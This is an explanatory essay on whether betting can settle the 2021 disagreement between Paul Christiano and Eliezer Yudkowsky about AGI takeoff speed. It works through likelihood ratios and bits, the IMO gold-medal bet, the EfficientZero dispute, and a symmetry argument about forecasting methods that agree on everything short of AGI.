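# Can bets settle a disagreement between AI forecasting methods that differ only about AGI?

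## Two ways of forecasting AGI, and how a bet tests a forecaster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect a takeoff of several years that everyone can see coming, while others expect a short one with little warning. Betting is an old remedy for disagreements about the future. Each side states in advance what it expects, and the outcome gives some evidence of who understood the matter better.

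Settling a disagreement with a bet is difficult when the two sides disagree only about AGI. Two forecasters might read the same papers, give the same account of the past ten years of AI, and predict nearly the same benchmark scores, chip sales and investment for next year. But one expects AGI to bring years of accelerating growth, while the other expects the world to look ordinary until it abruptly ends. If next year's numbers turn out about as both expected, an onlooker will know no more than before about whom to believe.

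Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came close to this position in September 2021, when they tried to turn a dispute about takeoff into bets. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that this was difficult because the worlds they expect "look the same until you are dead," since Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies.

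### The two methods

Christiano extends measured trends. He takes a recorded quantity, such as a benchmark score or the computing power needed to reach a given result, looks at how it has changed with effort, and projects the effort forward. He thinks this has worked far better in the past than other ways of forecasting. He also thinks jumps occur in fields where few people work and little money is at stake. The board game Go was such a field until the AI company DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had mostly been left to individual programmers. As a technology becomes an industry, he expects jumps to become rare. He thinks AGI will come out of a very heavily funded industry, and that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, someone will have built and profited from a slightly worse one. He formally predicts that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world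 output, which now doubles about every 25 years, doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Yudkowsky reasons from what intelligence is and what it can do, and he thinks the processes that produce a trend may change. His main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than 10% of the effect on the world, so he thinks a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average but runs away at 1.001. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from showing up in the economic figures, since a car that handles only 99% of road situations isn't allowed on the road. Together, these arguments lead to a forecast in which world output grows at its usual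 few percent until AGI arrives. Earlier trends may give no sign that AGI is coming, although someone will always be able to find one afterwards that was smooth throughout.

Both pictures are compatible with the same underlying curve. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year on a scale that nobody can yet measure well. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Anyone who later discovered the right scale would draw one smooth curve through both years. The forecasters disagree about how well someone at an early point on that curve can use it to predict the events people care about.

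Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over a historical case of this kind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind needs ten trillion operations per second, and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky grants that the hardware curve held, but thinks Moravec went wrong in inferring anything else from it, such as a date for humanlike AI. Christiano reads Moravec as implying a date of about 2030 for humanlike AI, which in 2021 still looked like a respectable guess, even by Yudkowsky's standards.

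### What a bet measures

A bet needs a question with a clear answer and a probability from each side. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he would not be surprised by some advance, Christiano kept asking for a number, because someone who would not be surprised may give the advance a 2% chance or a 40% chance. If the advance doesn't happen, that counts against a 40% forecast much more than a 2% forecast.

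The one bet they did reach shows how the numbers work. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gives 8%, and Yudkowsky 16%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in one of the years 2022 to 2025. The likelihood ratio is the probability one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other view gave to it. If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If none does, what counts is the probability each man gave to failure, and the ratio is 0.92/0.84, about 1.10, in Christiano's favour. An onlooker who starts with some odds on one forecaster over the other then revises them:

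new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratios from independent events multiply, but it is easier to add their base-2 logarithms, which are measured in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Yudkowsky stood to gain 1 bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. We can also score each forecaster separately by the base-2 logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. The difference between the two scores is the same number of bits. With this logarithmic score, a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating the probability he really believes.

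The stakes are lopsided because the probabilities are low. If the two men had said 1/3 and 2/3, Yudkowsky would still have gained 1 bit from a gold medal, but he would also have lost 1 bit from a failure. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of 2 in credit for predicting an AI gold medal, and invited him to state a higher probability publicly, so that he would also lose more if no medal came.

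*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* interprets such a ratio in two ways. In a mixture of experts, a pooled forecast in which each forecaster has a weight, the ratio is the factor by which their relative weights should change. The second interpretation uses two gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to make a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Suppose each starts with 1,000 units and they trade at 12%, midway between their probabilities. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If not, Christiano ends with about 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955, a ratio of 1.10 to one.

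A reader objected that telling onlookers to double the weight they give one forecaster was much too strong when neither forecaster had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor nearer 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a prescription and moved it to a footnote. The arithmetic is exact, but the numbers it starts from were fairly rough guesses.

When both sides give an event the same probability, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0 whatever happens, however surprising the outcome. If both gave an event 1% and it occurs, both have done badly, and an onlooker may reasonably trust both of them less than a third person who gave it 30%. But the onlooker has no new reason to prefer either of the two.

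### Eight bets at 4% and 12%

Small gaps between probabilities yield little evidence per event, so Christiano's idea was to collect many of them. In the comments of late 2021 he supposed that he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12% on each of eight events. If none of the eight happens, the ratio in Christiano's favour is

(0.96/0.88)^8 ≈ 2.01

or almost exactly one bit. If one event happens and seven do not, the ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is

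(0.12/0.04) × (0.88/0.96)^7 ≈ 1.63

In a comment thread, Christiano gave a figure of "~1.5" for this second case, which is approximately right. A single hit is worth a factor of 3, which outweighs all seven misses combined.

| Events that happen, out of eight | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.01 for the 4% side |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.63 for the 12% side |
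| Two | 3.5% | 19% | 5.34 for the 12% side |

The middle columns show that even if 12% is exactly right, there is a better than one-in-three chance that none of the eight events happens, which would give one bit of evidence to the wrong side. On average, the eight bets yield 0.46 bits in favour of the right side if the true probability is 4%, and 0.64 bits if it is 12%. Moving an onlooker from even odds to 95% confidence takes a little over 4 bits, or roughly fifty to seventy-five events of this kind. Fewer events are needed when the two forecasts are further apart. Christiano also suggested a batch of five events at 20% and 5%, where the likelihood ratio would have been about 2.4 in his favour if none of them had happened.

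All of this assumes that the events are independent. If all eight depend on one cause, such as whether a large laboratory decides to spend money on a problem, they count as something closer to one event. In the extreme case, where either all eight happen or none do, eight failures give the 4% side a ratio of 1.09 instead of 2.

### A prediction, a person, a method

At a minimum, a bet tests a single prediction, and even that may only loosely reflect the belief behind it. Christiano firmly believed that the hardest olympiad problems are very hard for machines. A gold medal is a loose proxy for this because in some years solving four of the six problems is enough, some geometry problems may be solvable by brute calculation, and the terms of the bet allowed a machine four annual attempts. He therefore put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and the chance of solving the hardest problem on an exam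 paper at only 4%.

Bets on many questions across many fields begin to test the forecaster. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. A good record on such bets would be some reason to listen to that forecaster about AGI, but it would not show where the accuracy came from. Christiano expected to win partly because he knew current machine learning better, which he called a boring reason. Effort also affects accuracy. His probability for a gold medal rose from 4% to 8% after he went through ten years of past papers and saw that other people's estimates were higher. That doubling had nothing to do with his views on takeoff, and it was as large as the gap that then remained between him and Yudkowsky.

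A question tests a forecasting method only if the method itself determines the probability, regardless of what else the forecaster has read, and the rival method gives a different answer. The olympiad bet may not have met these conditions. Yudkowsky asked whether an early gold medal would count against Christiano's view, since Christiano could reply that existing theorem-proving systems were small and cheap, and that a model a hundred times larger might leap ahead. Christiano said that an early gold would greatly surprise him, but granted that he could not easily derive his forecast from a trend because the field had too little history. A gold medal would therefore have counted against his guess about how much easy progress remained at least as much as against trend extrapolation. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* took Yudkowsky's side for reasons that the commenter thought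 were different from his, which is possible because different reasoning can lead to the same probability. Alexander admitted that he had not worked out how the bet related to takeoff, and advised readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky's view if an AI won the medal.

A worse obstacle is that forecasters with different methods use the same tools for short-run questions. Yudkowsky does not derive next year's benchmark scores from the nature of intelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could. He pointed out that both men knew the research on superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts of world events, and that both were likely to predict the near future by extending straight trend lines as long as there were any to extend. When such a forecast comes true, it supports trend extrapolation, whichever man made it. Yudkowsky's causal account leads to different forecasts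 only where he expects the trends to break, and it does not specify when that will happen.

Christiano doubted that the two methods' predictions fully overlapped outside AGI. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break, and that this tendency should also show in his forecasts about ordinary technologies, where enough small bets would expose it. If it never showed, the symmetry argument would remain. Two methods that gave the same predictions for everything checked so far have the same record, so neither side can say that the record has refuted the other.

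Even the takeoff would separate Christiano's and Yudkowsky's scores by less than their rhetoric suggests. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If one happened, a rival who had been certain of it would outscore him by a factor of 3, or about 1.6 bits. Christiano gave perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme version that Yudkowsky has in mind, so the factor there would be between 5 and 10.

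## The 2021 search for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The search for a bet grew out of an online chat on 14 September 2021, in which Yudkowsky responded passage by passage to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He wrote that the essay convinces the same sort of person who believed the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and was then surprised by AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program), GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes). Christiano replied the same evening that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, looked more wrong than right to him, and he offered to put bets about 2025 on record. MIRI (2021), the institute Yudkowsky founded, published the transcript on 22 November.

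That evening Yudkowsky and Christiano considered Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer code, as a subject for a bet. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano said Codex wasn't useful yet either, and that he would take bets on it. He expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, and a large gain in programming speed well before any takeoff. Yudkowsky hadn't used Codex and didn't propose terms for a bet.

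They then got stuck on what Christiano was predicting. Christiano expected that at some point AI would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether this would already be true if a narrow algorithm designed better chips and researchers using them wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field had to move twice as fast, even with its actual bottlenecks. Yudkowsky thought the events that Christiano said had to come before a takeoff could happen in many ways that did not lead to Christiano's conclusion.

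### The offer to bet on anything

A week later, on 21 September, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued for most of a day. Cotra largely shared Christiano's expectations and spent much of the time trying to make the disagreement measurable. Christiano offered to bet against any prediction Yudkowsky stated, or to forecast any topic Yudkowsky named and let him bet against the forecast. He suggested betting on the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the sizes of industries and the price of computing power. He thought his way of reasoning was better and expected to win. He was also annoyed that Yudkowsky kept appealing to a track record, because he could not see what that meant unless Yudkowsky believed his own predictions were better.

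Yudkowsky said he would bet if Christiano made a prediction narrow enough for him to disagree with, using his own model. But if Christiano forecast that Moore's law would stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky would forecast the same, because he didn't think he knew anything special about it. Christiano admitted that he was going to extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky answered that any superforecaster could do that, and that he could ask one and get the same numbers. He expected some trends to break upwards, but in 2015 he could not have said that Go would be the one. He did not claim to know much about the years before the end.

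Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky must eventually disagree with the superforecasters and asked where the disagreement would first show. Yudkowsky predicted that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as it had been shorter in Go than in chess. Christiano accepted immediately and asked for a domain, and Cotra proposed MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Yudkowsky then expected that they would end up with nothing to bet on, because someone would collect data showing that the time programs took to go from amateur to champion had been shrinking, and Christiano would forecast that it would keep shrinking at the same rate. Christiano replied that if they agreed about all such numbers, he was back to being "very skeptical of a claimed track record difference between our models".

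They also tried to find a financial bet. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected an orderly world should be willing to sell cheap insurance against disorder, so he wanted to buy options on a portfolio of trends, which would pay if the trends broke upwards. Cotra didn't see why Christiano would sell below the market price, since he trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did. Christiano said they both knew how often markets jump, and offered better than market odds against sharp rises. This confused Yudkowsky, who remembered Christiano as the one expecting world output to double in four years. Christiano explained he had covered that possibility by owning shares. He asked instead for any way to quantify how much breaks upwards, and said they would then have a bet.

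Christiano was willing to bet against superforecasters on most machine learning questions, and said Yudkowsky could copy their forecasts. Yudkowsky found this more promising, because beating superforecasters would at least show that a person's style of thinking works somewhere. But he decided not to spend effort learning to beat them himself just to prove a point, and Christiano thought that was fair.

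By late afternoon, Christiano and Yudkowsky had a fallback, which was to say roughly what they expected over the next three years and have someone review it afterwards. If one of them gave the other's prediction a thumbs-up and it came true, it would not count as evidence for either side. They hid some of their figures behind spoiler tags so that neither would anchor on the other's guess.

### Cotra's basket of benchmarks

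The next transcript of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky covers conversations between then and 24 September. It begins with a discussion of histories of ship sizes, bridge lengths and explosives, which the research group AI Impacts had collected to see how often technologies improve abruptly. Yudkowsky saw no connection between bridges and AGI, and compared the exercise to measuring, at the dawn of humanity, how high earlier species flew to judge whether a new one might leave the atmosphere. Cotra answered that the histories were relevant to the narrower question of how often one innovation greatly improves something that many people are already trying hard to improve.

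She thought the two men placed the equivalent of the first aeroplane flight, at Kitty Hawk in 1903, at different points in the history of AI. In Yudkowsky's account, that equivalent is AGI, and all AI so far corresponds to earlier forms of travel. In Christiano's account, it has already happened and was something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. What remains is the long development from a shaky prototype to commercial aircraft. The record up to 2021 fitted both accounts. Yudkowsky similarly said that each man believed his model followed from the present-day world, so each asked the other for a surprising prediction about that world and was disappointed.

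Cotra then proposed a bet on a basket of N performance measures, each with a known relation between a model's size and its score. The bet would be that the relation breaks upwards in more than K of them within two or three years. Christiano would expect a model ten times larger, from the same family, to score about what the trend implied, while Yudkowsky expected new inventions to bend such trends now and then. Yudkowsky had complained that he couldn't tell in advance which trend would break, but with a basket he only had to be right about how many. Cotra thought they could find somebody to put the benchmarks together.

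Suppose the basket holds ten independent measures, and Christiano gives each a 5% chance of breaking upwards while Yudkowsky gives each 15%. The probability of two or more breaks is then about 9% for Christiano and about 46% for Yudkowsky. Two or more breaks would favor Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 5.3, and fewer would favor Christiano by about 1.7. But the actual search lacked such rates. Neither man ever stated any, and Yudkowsky doubted that theirs would differ if they did.

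Yudkowsky was nervous about what would count as a break in a trend, and more so about the probabilities. He expected that both men would look up how often such trends had broken before and use that figure as their probability. He imagined himself protesting "No that is MY trend" and Christiano replying that he was allowed to follow trends like any superforecaster. Yudkowsky would then complain that Christiano's worldview, without the data, would have led him to predict fewer breaks, and Christiano would ask why Yudkowsky wasn't predicting more.

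He also doubted benchmarks because researchers tune their systems to a score once they have one to aim at. The score may then stay on trend even as it becomes a worse measure of the ability it was meant to track, so he expected benchmarked trends to hold up better than most. People's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to tune for, but also much harder to bet on.

Cotra answered part of this by pointing out that the bet needed only the relation between size and performance, not a trend in the time from amateur to champion. Christiano said he trusted that relation, and Yudkowsky said inventions would upset it. Yudkowsky agreed with Cotra in principle but remained pessimistic about settling terms, though he granted that he might be "overly gloomy". He was predicting how a negotiation would go, and he and Christiano could have tested that prediction in an hour by each writing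 down a number. Christiano had said on 21 September that he liked betting on numbers because the two of them would probably disagree about any given number.

### "Fine and symmetrical"

Christiano, who had not been following the discussion closely, said he wanted to bet on anything largely because he was frustrated at hearing that "people like Paul get surprised by reality", which he thought was nonsense. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, said he generally expected trends in a fixed technology to break down often, and trends across technologies to jump occasionally when something new comes along. He said he would have to see superforecasters say something different before he could bet against them, and he did not know that they did.

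In a reply that people later quoted, Christiano said that if Yudkowsky wanted to say that "this sort of reasoning is garbage empirically", he "ought to be willing to bet about something". If they were instead saying "we agree about all of the empirics" and somehow made different predictions about AGI, Christiano considered that "fine and symmetrical".

Christiano chose the word "garbage", but Yudkowsky had already made the charge on 21 September. In the earlier talk with Christiano and colleagues, he described his reaction to Christiano's thinking as seeing "a whole style of thought that never works". Christiano also made the symmetry argument that day, while saying that complete agreement before the end seemed crazy to him. He found it odd that there should be a deep truth about AGI that would surprise people like him, but no other such facts anywhere in the world. He could see how that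 might happen, though, and added, "I also understand the symmetry of the situation."

Yudkowsky softened the charge in reply, saying he had been trying to turn it into a report about himself. When he tried to use Christiano's style of thought, it seemed to fit even the past badly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing and not another. Christiano thought that even this should yield a test. Yudkowsky could apply the style as he understood it, find a future prediction that looked bad, and bring it to Christiano, who would either explain why the application was invalid or bet on the prediction. If Yudkowsky found no risky prediction, Christiano would go on rejecting the claim that the style was "empirically ruled out".

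Christiano conceded little. He accepted that Yudkowsky could hold a different view of AGI without offering a bet, and he did not think the claim about track records was central to Yudkowsky's argument. He only meant to set that claim aside until they found a disagreement they could foresee.

Yudkowsky did not accept that the record was even. He suggested that betting would be easier if neither of them could look at graphs and each had to predict from, say, the values for 2010 and 2011 alone. When Christiano and colleagues later returned to the point, Christiano said that both men felt their views were very consistent with the present world, and that each presumably thought the other's view would have done worse at predicting it in advance. The evidence might favour one of them, he said, but they had no quick way to find out which, because both already knew how things had turned out.

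### Working backwards from the end

Yudkowsky instead proposed postponing the betting. Because they did disagree about the final days, he wanted to start there and work backwards, asking at each step which of their two worlds an event would fit better. He offered some signs that would favour Christiano, such as enormous spending on a single model. But he objected that Christiano had not specified when these signs would appear, so they could show that Christiano was right but not that Yudkowsky was. He asked for events that would make Christiano worry in turn.

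In an earlier attempt to find a bet, Yudkowsky had asked what should not happen before world output had doubled over a four-year period, and Christiano had ruled out whatever would itself have caused the doubling. Yudkowsky called this reply "overly valid" because it followed too directly from Christiano's premises to reveal anything. A demanding Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human before skilled judges, had not produced a bet either, because Christiano didn't expect a machine to pass before the four-year doubling and Yudkowsky didn't expect one to pass before the end. Christiano now gave a probability for an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis before rapid economic growth, but neither man's view turned out to depend much on such a proof.

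On 24 September they came closer to a bet by discussing how much a single invention could improve results. Christiano said he would be surprised if, a few years later, one clever idea in a crowded field helped more than quadrupling the spending on computing. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, seemed to report a gain of between ten and a hundred times on translation, and he counted that as evidence against his own view. He expected such gains to shrink as fields grew. Yudkowsky expected more gains that big, and said he was increasingly optimistic about finding a test. But how surprised Christiano would be depended on how many people were working in a field and how much money was at stake. The laboratories were not yet close to covering their costs, and Yudkowsky thought it a shame that Christiano's view could not be falsified until they were.

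### Arguing about known facts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about Go since the start without settling what it showed, even though Yudkowsky came to prefer arguing about the past because known outcomes should make it easier. Looking at DeepMind's figures with colleagues, Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was some 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of the earlier trend. After adjusting for better hardware and other distortions, Christiano settled on about ten years, up from his estimate of five or six at the start of that day.

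Christiano at first measured progress in Go in stones, the game's unit of handicap. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked that unit in hindsight to make Go look predictable, and thought Elo was the obvious measure. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. Agreeing on a figure of ten years would not have helped much anyway, because Christiano read it as the kind of jump he expected in a neglected field, and Yudkowsky thought AGI could arrive in just that way. Yudkowsky also asked whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo's win before the event, and Christiano had no such forecast to hand.

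Evidence recalled from memory was also unreliable. Yudkowsky's example of superforecasters failing was that they had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, in a match AlphaGo won. A reader later checked the records of two public forecasting sites and found that, just before the first game in March 2016, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind.

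Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to interpret the evolution of intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that if extra brain tissue were enough to produce intelligence, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been a relatively smaller burden for them. He concluded that humans' ancestors had better algorithms. Christiano pointed to birds and primates, whose brains had both been growing at an accelerating rate, and thought that size explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Cotra observed that each man thought both evolution and the history of technology supported his view.

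### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a paper that had come out only days earlier and was new to both of them. It described EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained its own system, MuZero, on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI, because it concerned the line of research he considered closest to AGI and DeepMind had put substantial effort into that research.

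The size of the improvement was unclear. The paper reported scores 170% and 180% better than the previous best, depending on the average used. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, first misread these as 1.7 and 1.8 times the old score, rather than 2.7 and 2.8 times. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores means little, and that it would be more useful to ask how many more frames the older system would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that frames were the better unit. The ratio of 2,000 between the two training runs was only an upper limit on the improvement, since MuZero had also reached a higher level of play. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated the true figure at around four.

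Christiano also disputed the baseline. He argued that MuZero had not been designed to learn from so few frames, and that the previous record at that task belonged to SPR, a system from a much smaller academic group. In his view, a system that combined SPR's better prediction of how a game would develop with MuZero's better search through possible moves would obviously beat both. He roughly estimated that the field had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and now fourfold again, which he did not find mind-blowing. He suspected that the latest gain was somewhat larger than Gwern thought, and granted that this would make it "at least possibly surprising".

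Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that Christiano, given his view, had to "either defy or excuse" a big jump. If the excuse was that few people had worked on the problem for two years, then the last step to AGI might also come from a similarly neglected line of research. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, added that DeepMind cared about both Atari and learning from little data. If progress is smooth because laboratories work hard on whatever leads to AGI, then DeepMind's neglect of this problem should count against Christiano's view.

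Christiano rejected the choice between saying that the paper defied his view and excusing it. He thought a fourfold jump becomes less likely as more people aim at the same target and as earlier progress becomes steadier, but never impossible. He argued that Yudkowsky could not gain much by pointing to single events that Christiano would have given about 10%, unless Yudkowsky gave them a higher probability and accepted the loss when they didn't happen. Christiano agreed that his view rested on something like the assumption Yudkowsky had found, that AGI will come out of a crowded and well-funded line of work. He considered learning Atari from two hours of play more than a thousand times as neglected as anything close to AGI would be. He would have been really surprised if the paper had supplied a crucial ingredient for working robots.

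Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked on 5 November why the argument had continued after the estimate of a fourfold gain appeared. He had thought Yudkowsky was claiming an improvement of at least tenfold. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, as he had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He added that he wasn't yet sure of Gwern's estimate, but that a fourfold gain over two years was standard for software and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. Later that month Christiano asked for credit, because his view had given the more concentrated predictions and the result was boring. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, telling him "you win a Bayes point." He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news, which tends to be less exciting on inspection.

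The conceded point was small. If Christiano had given a dramatic jump a 10% probability and Yudkowsky 20%, its absence would have favored Christiano by 0.17 bits, while its occurrence would have favored Yudkowsky by a full bit. Christiano said that it was not a big update and belonged in a portfolio with many others. He also admitted that they still did not know exactly how large the gain was. The concession came only after several people had spent days on the unit, the baseline and the history of one benchmark. They had done nothing comparable for AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2 before using them as evidence.

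### Scoring the debate of 2008

Yudkowsky based his claim that reality surprises people like Christiano largely on his 2008 debate with Hanson about whether AI would improve suddenly. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson had expected separate tools for separate domains and smooth progress in each, and that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had refuted him. In his September exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he had been wrong too, because events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He said in November that arguing with Hanson had made him much too conservative about how soon AI would come and how early it would generalize.

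One forecaster disputed the scoring on LessWrong, a forum where the transcripts appeared, because nobody had fixed the meaning of the 2008 statements in advance, so a reader could match them to later events in many ways. The forecaster added that the statements came without probabilities, so they could not be scored or counted as a track record. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the forecaster had welcomed an essay that used equally loose evidence to argue that Yudkowsky had a bad record. The forecaster answered that when someone claims to have predicted well, it is fair to point to unscored statements that look wrong. This seems right, but the 2008 debate still provides no usable likelihood ratio for either side.

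Even if Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson, we would have learned little about Christiano. Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Christiano had more of a clue than the people who had gone along with Hanson, but said that it is important to make such claims before the event.

### Who had been unwilling to bet

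In comments on the transcripts in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about who should make the next move toward a bet. Christiano said that he had offered to bet on anything and had listed areas where he expected Yudkowsky to do worse, including how often trends break and where AI profits would come from. He said that if Yudkowsky had made him the same offer, he would have picked a question and they would already have some bets. Yudkowsky thought that the person who finds the future more orderly should describe it. He suggested that Christiano could publish predictions for the next five years and get credit if they came true, even if nobody took the other side. Christiano did not see how that would help, because if he published twenty forecasts of unlikely events and two of the events happened, nobody could tell whether Yudkowsky would have done better.

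Christiano also stopped calling the situation symmetrical. In November he said it was "not at all symmetrical", because he expected to win on almost any category of question that could be specified. He added in the comments that his beliefs about AGI were connected to beliefs about the near future, and that if Yudkowsky's were not, this was an important difference between them.

Other people later joined the dispute on LessWrong. One commenter, who had failed to agree on a bet with Nate Soares of MIRI, complained that Christiano's attempts with Yudkowsky had also made almost no progress. The commenter strongly praised Christiano's readiness to bet and criticized Yudkowsky for holding models that did not seem to constrain what he expected from moment to moment. Another commenter said that this was not an honest summary. Yudkowsky held that the journey is much harder to predict than the destination.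 He had also repeatedly proposed that Christiano list concrete predictions that amounted to smooth progress, and offered to bet against the list as a whole.

Christiano and colleagues' discussion on 21 September supports part of each account. Yudkowsky asked for a portfolio, and Christiano never wrote one down. But Yudkowsky said that if Christiano offered one, he might not take it himself, and that its value might lie in showing other people how unpredictable Christiano really thought the world was. Cotra then proposed nearly the same thing, a basket of benchmarks, and offered to find someone to assemble it. Yudkowsky expected the negotiation to fail, and the three of them moved on without choosing any benchmarks.

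## What follows when no bet can be found

Christiano said the situation would be "fine and symmetrical" only if he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything observable short of AGI, which he doubted. Two people whose forecasts differ only about AGI would meet that condition, so his argument applies to them even if it didn't apply to him and Yudkowsky.

### The symmetry argument

1. To say that observation has refuted a method is to say that the method made some observation unlikely, and that the observation occurred anyway.
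2. A critic who says this should be able to name the observation. It may be a past one, or a future one on which the critic expects the method to do badly.
3. Suppose the critic can name neither, because the critic's own method gives the same probability to every event that anyone has checked, and to every future event short of AGI that anyone can think of.
4. The charge then has no support, since any failure in the record would count equally against the critic's own method.
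5. What remains is two different predictions about AGI. Neither side can use that difference as evidence, because each prediction conflicts with the other to the same degree.

Step 2 includes future events because critics usually mean that a method will keep failing. Yudkowsky, for example, had described a style of thought that never works, which should therefore fail next year too. A critic could instead hold that the method failed in the past but will do well from now until AGI, perhaps because its users have learned which trends to follow. This criticism would rest entirely on past cases, so the critic would have to show what the method would have implied before anyone knew the results. Christiano and Yudkowsky got stuck on this kind of reconstruction when they argued about Go.

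Some numbers make the argument more definite. An onlooker is 60% confident in method A and 40% confident in method B. Both methods gave a 70% probability to each of twenty independent events, and fourteen of the events happened. Each method therefore gave this record a probability of 0.7^14 × 0.3^6, or about 0.0000049. The onlooker's new confidence in A is

(0.6 × 0.0000049) / (0.6 × 0.0000049 + 0.4 × 0.0000049) = 0.6

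The common factor cancels, as it would after two thousand events, or after twenty that both methods had considered nearly impossible.

Now suppose A gives a sudden takeoff a 30% chance and B gives it 90%. The onlooker's probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, before and after the twenty observations. If a sudden takeoff then occurs, the onlooker's confidence in A falls from 60% to one third.

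When the two methods have equally good records, the onlooker doesn't have to regard them as equally good, or their predictions about AGI as equally probable, because the reasons behind the 60% and the 40% still apply. Both methods have survived twenty observations, so surviving them is no sign that method A is right about AGI. Failing to find a test also doesn't show that none exists, and the search of September 2021 lasted a few days.

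Anyone who uses this argument is also bound by it. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his model seemed crazy because it implied crazy events at the end and none beforehand. If the record favours neither view, this can only be a judgement about how plausible the model was at the outset. Yudkowsky also couldn't later count several ordinary years as a success for his view. Christiano wrote in the comments that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterwards, "see how much the world looked like I said?"

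### Why a search may end without a bet

The simplest explanation is that the two sets of predictions coincide. Rohin Shah drew this conclusion from his summary of Yudkowsky's view. If Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on basically everything until whatever drives AI's impact suddenly goes from zero to one, no bet between them can pay out before then. The symmetry argument fully applies here. Christiano doubted, with good reason, that his predictions matched Yudkowsky's. He constantly saw things that looked to him like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a paper reporting a surprisingly large improvement or a laboratory failing to invest in larger models, and he saw significantly more evidence against it. Unless he had misjudged what Yudkowsky's view implied, their predictions differed somewhere.

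Predictions can also differ by too little to be useful. If method A gives each of the twenty events a 70% chance and method B gives each 68%, then fourteen successes raise the onlooker's confidence in A from 60% to 60.4%. If 70% is exactly right, someone who starts at even odds will need about 3,200 such events, on average, to become 95% confident in A. A long enough record would show which method was closer, but there aren't thousands of independent questions about AI each year.

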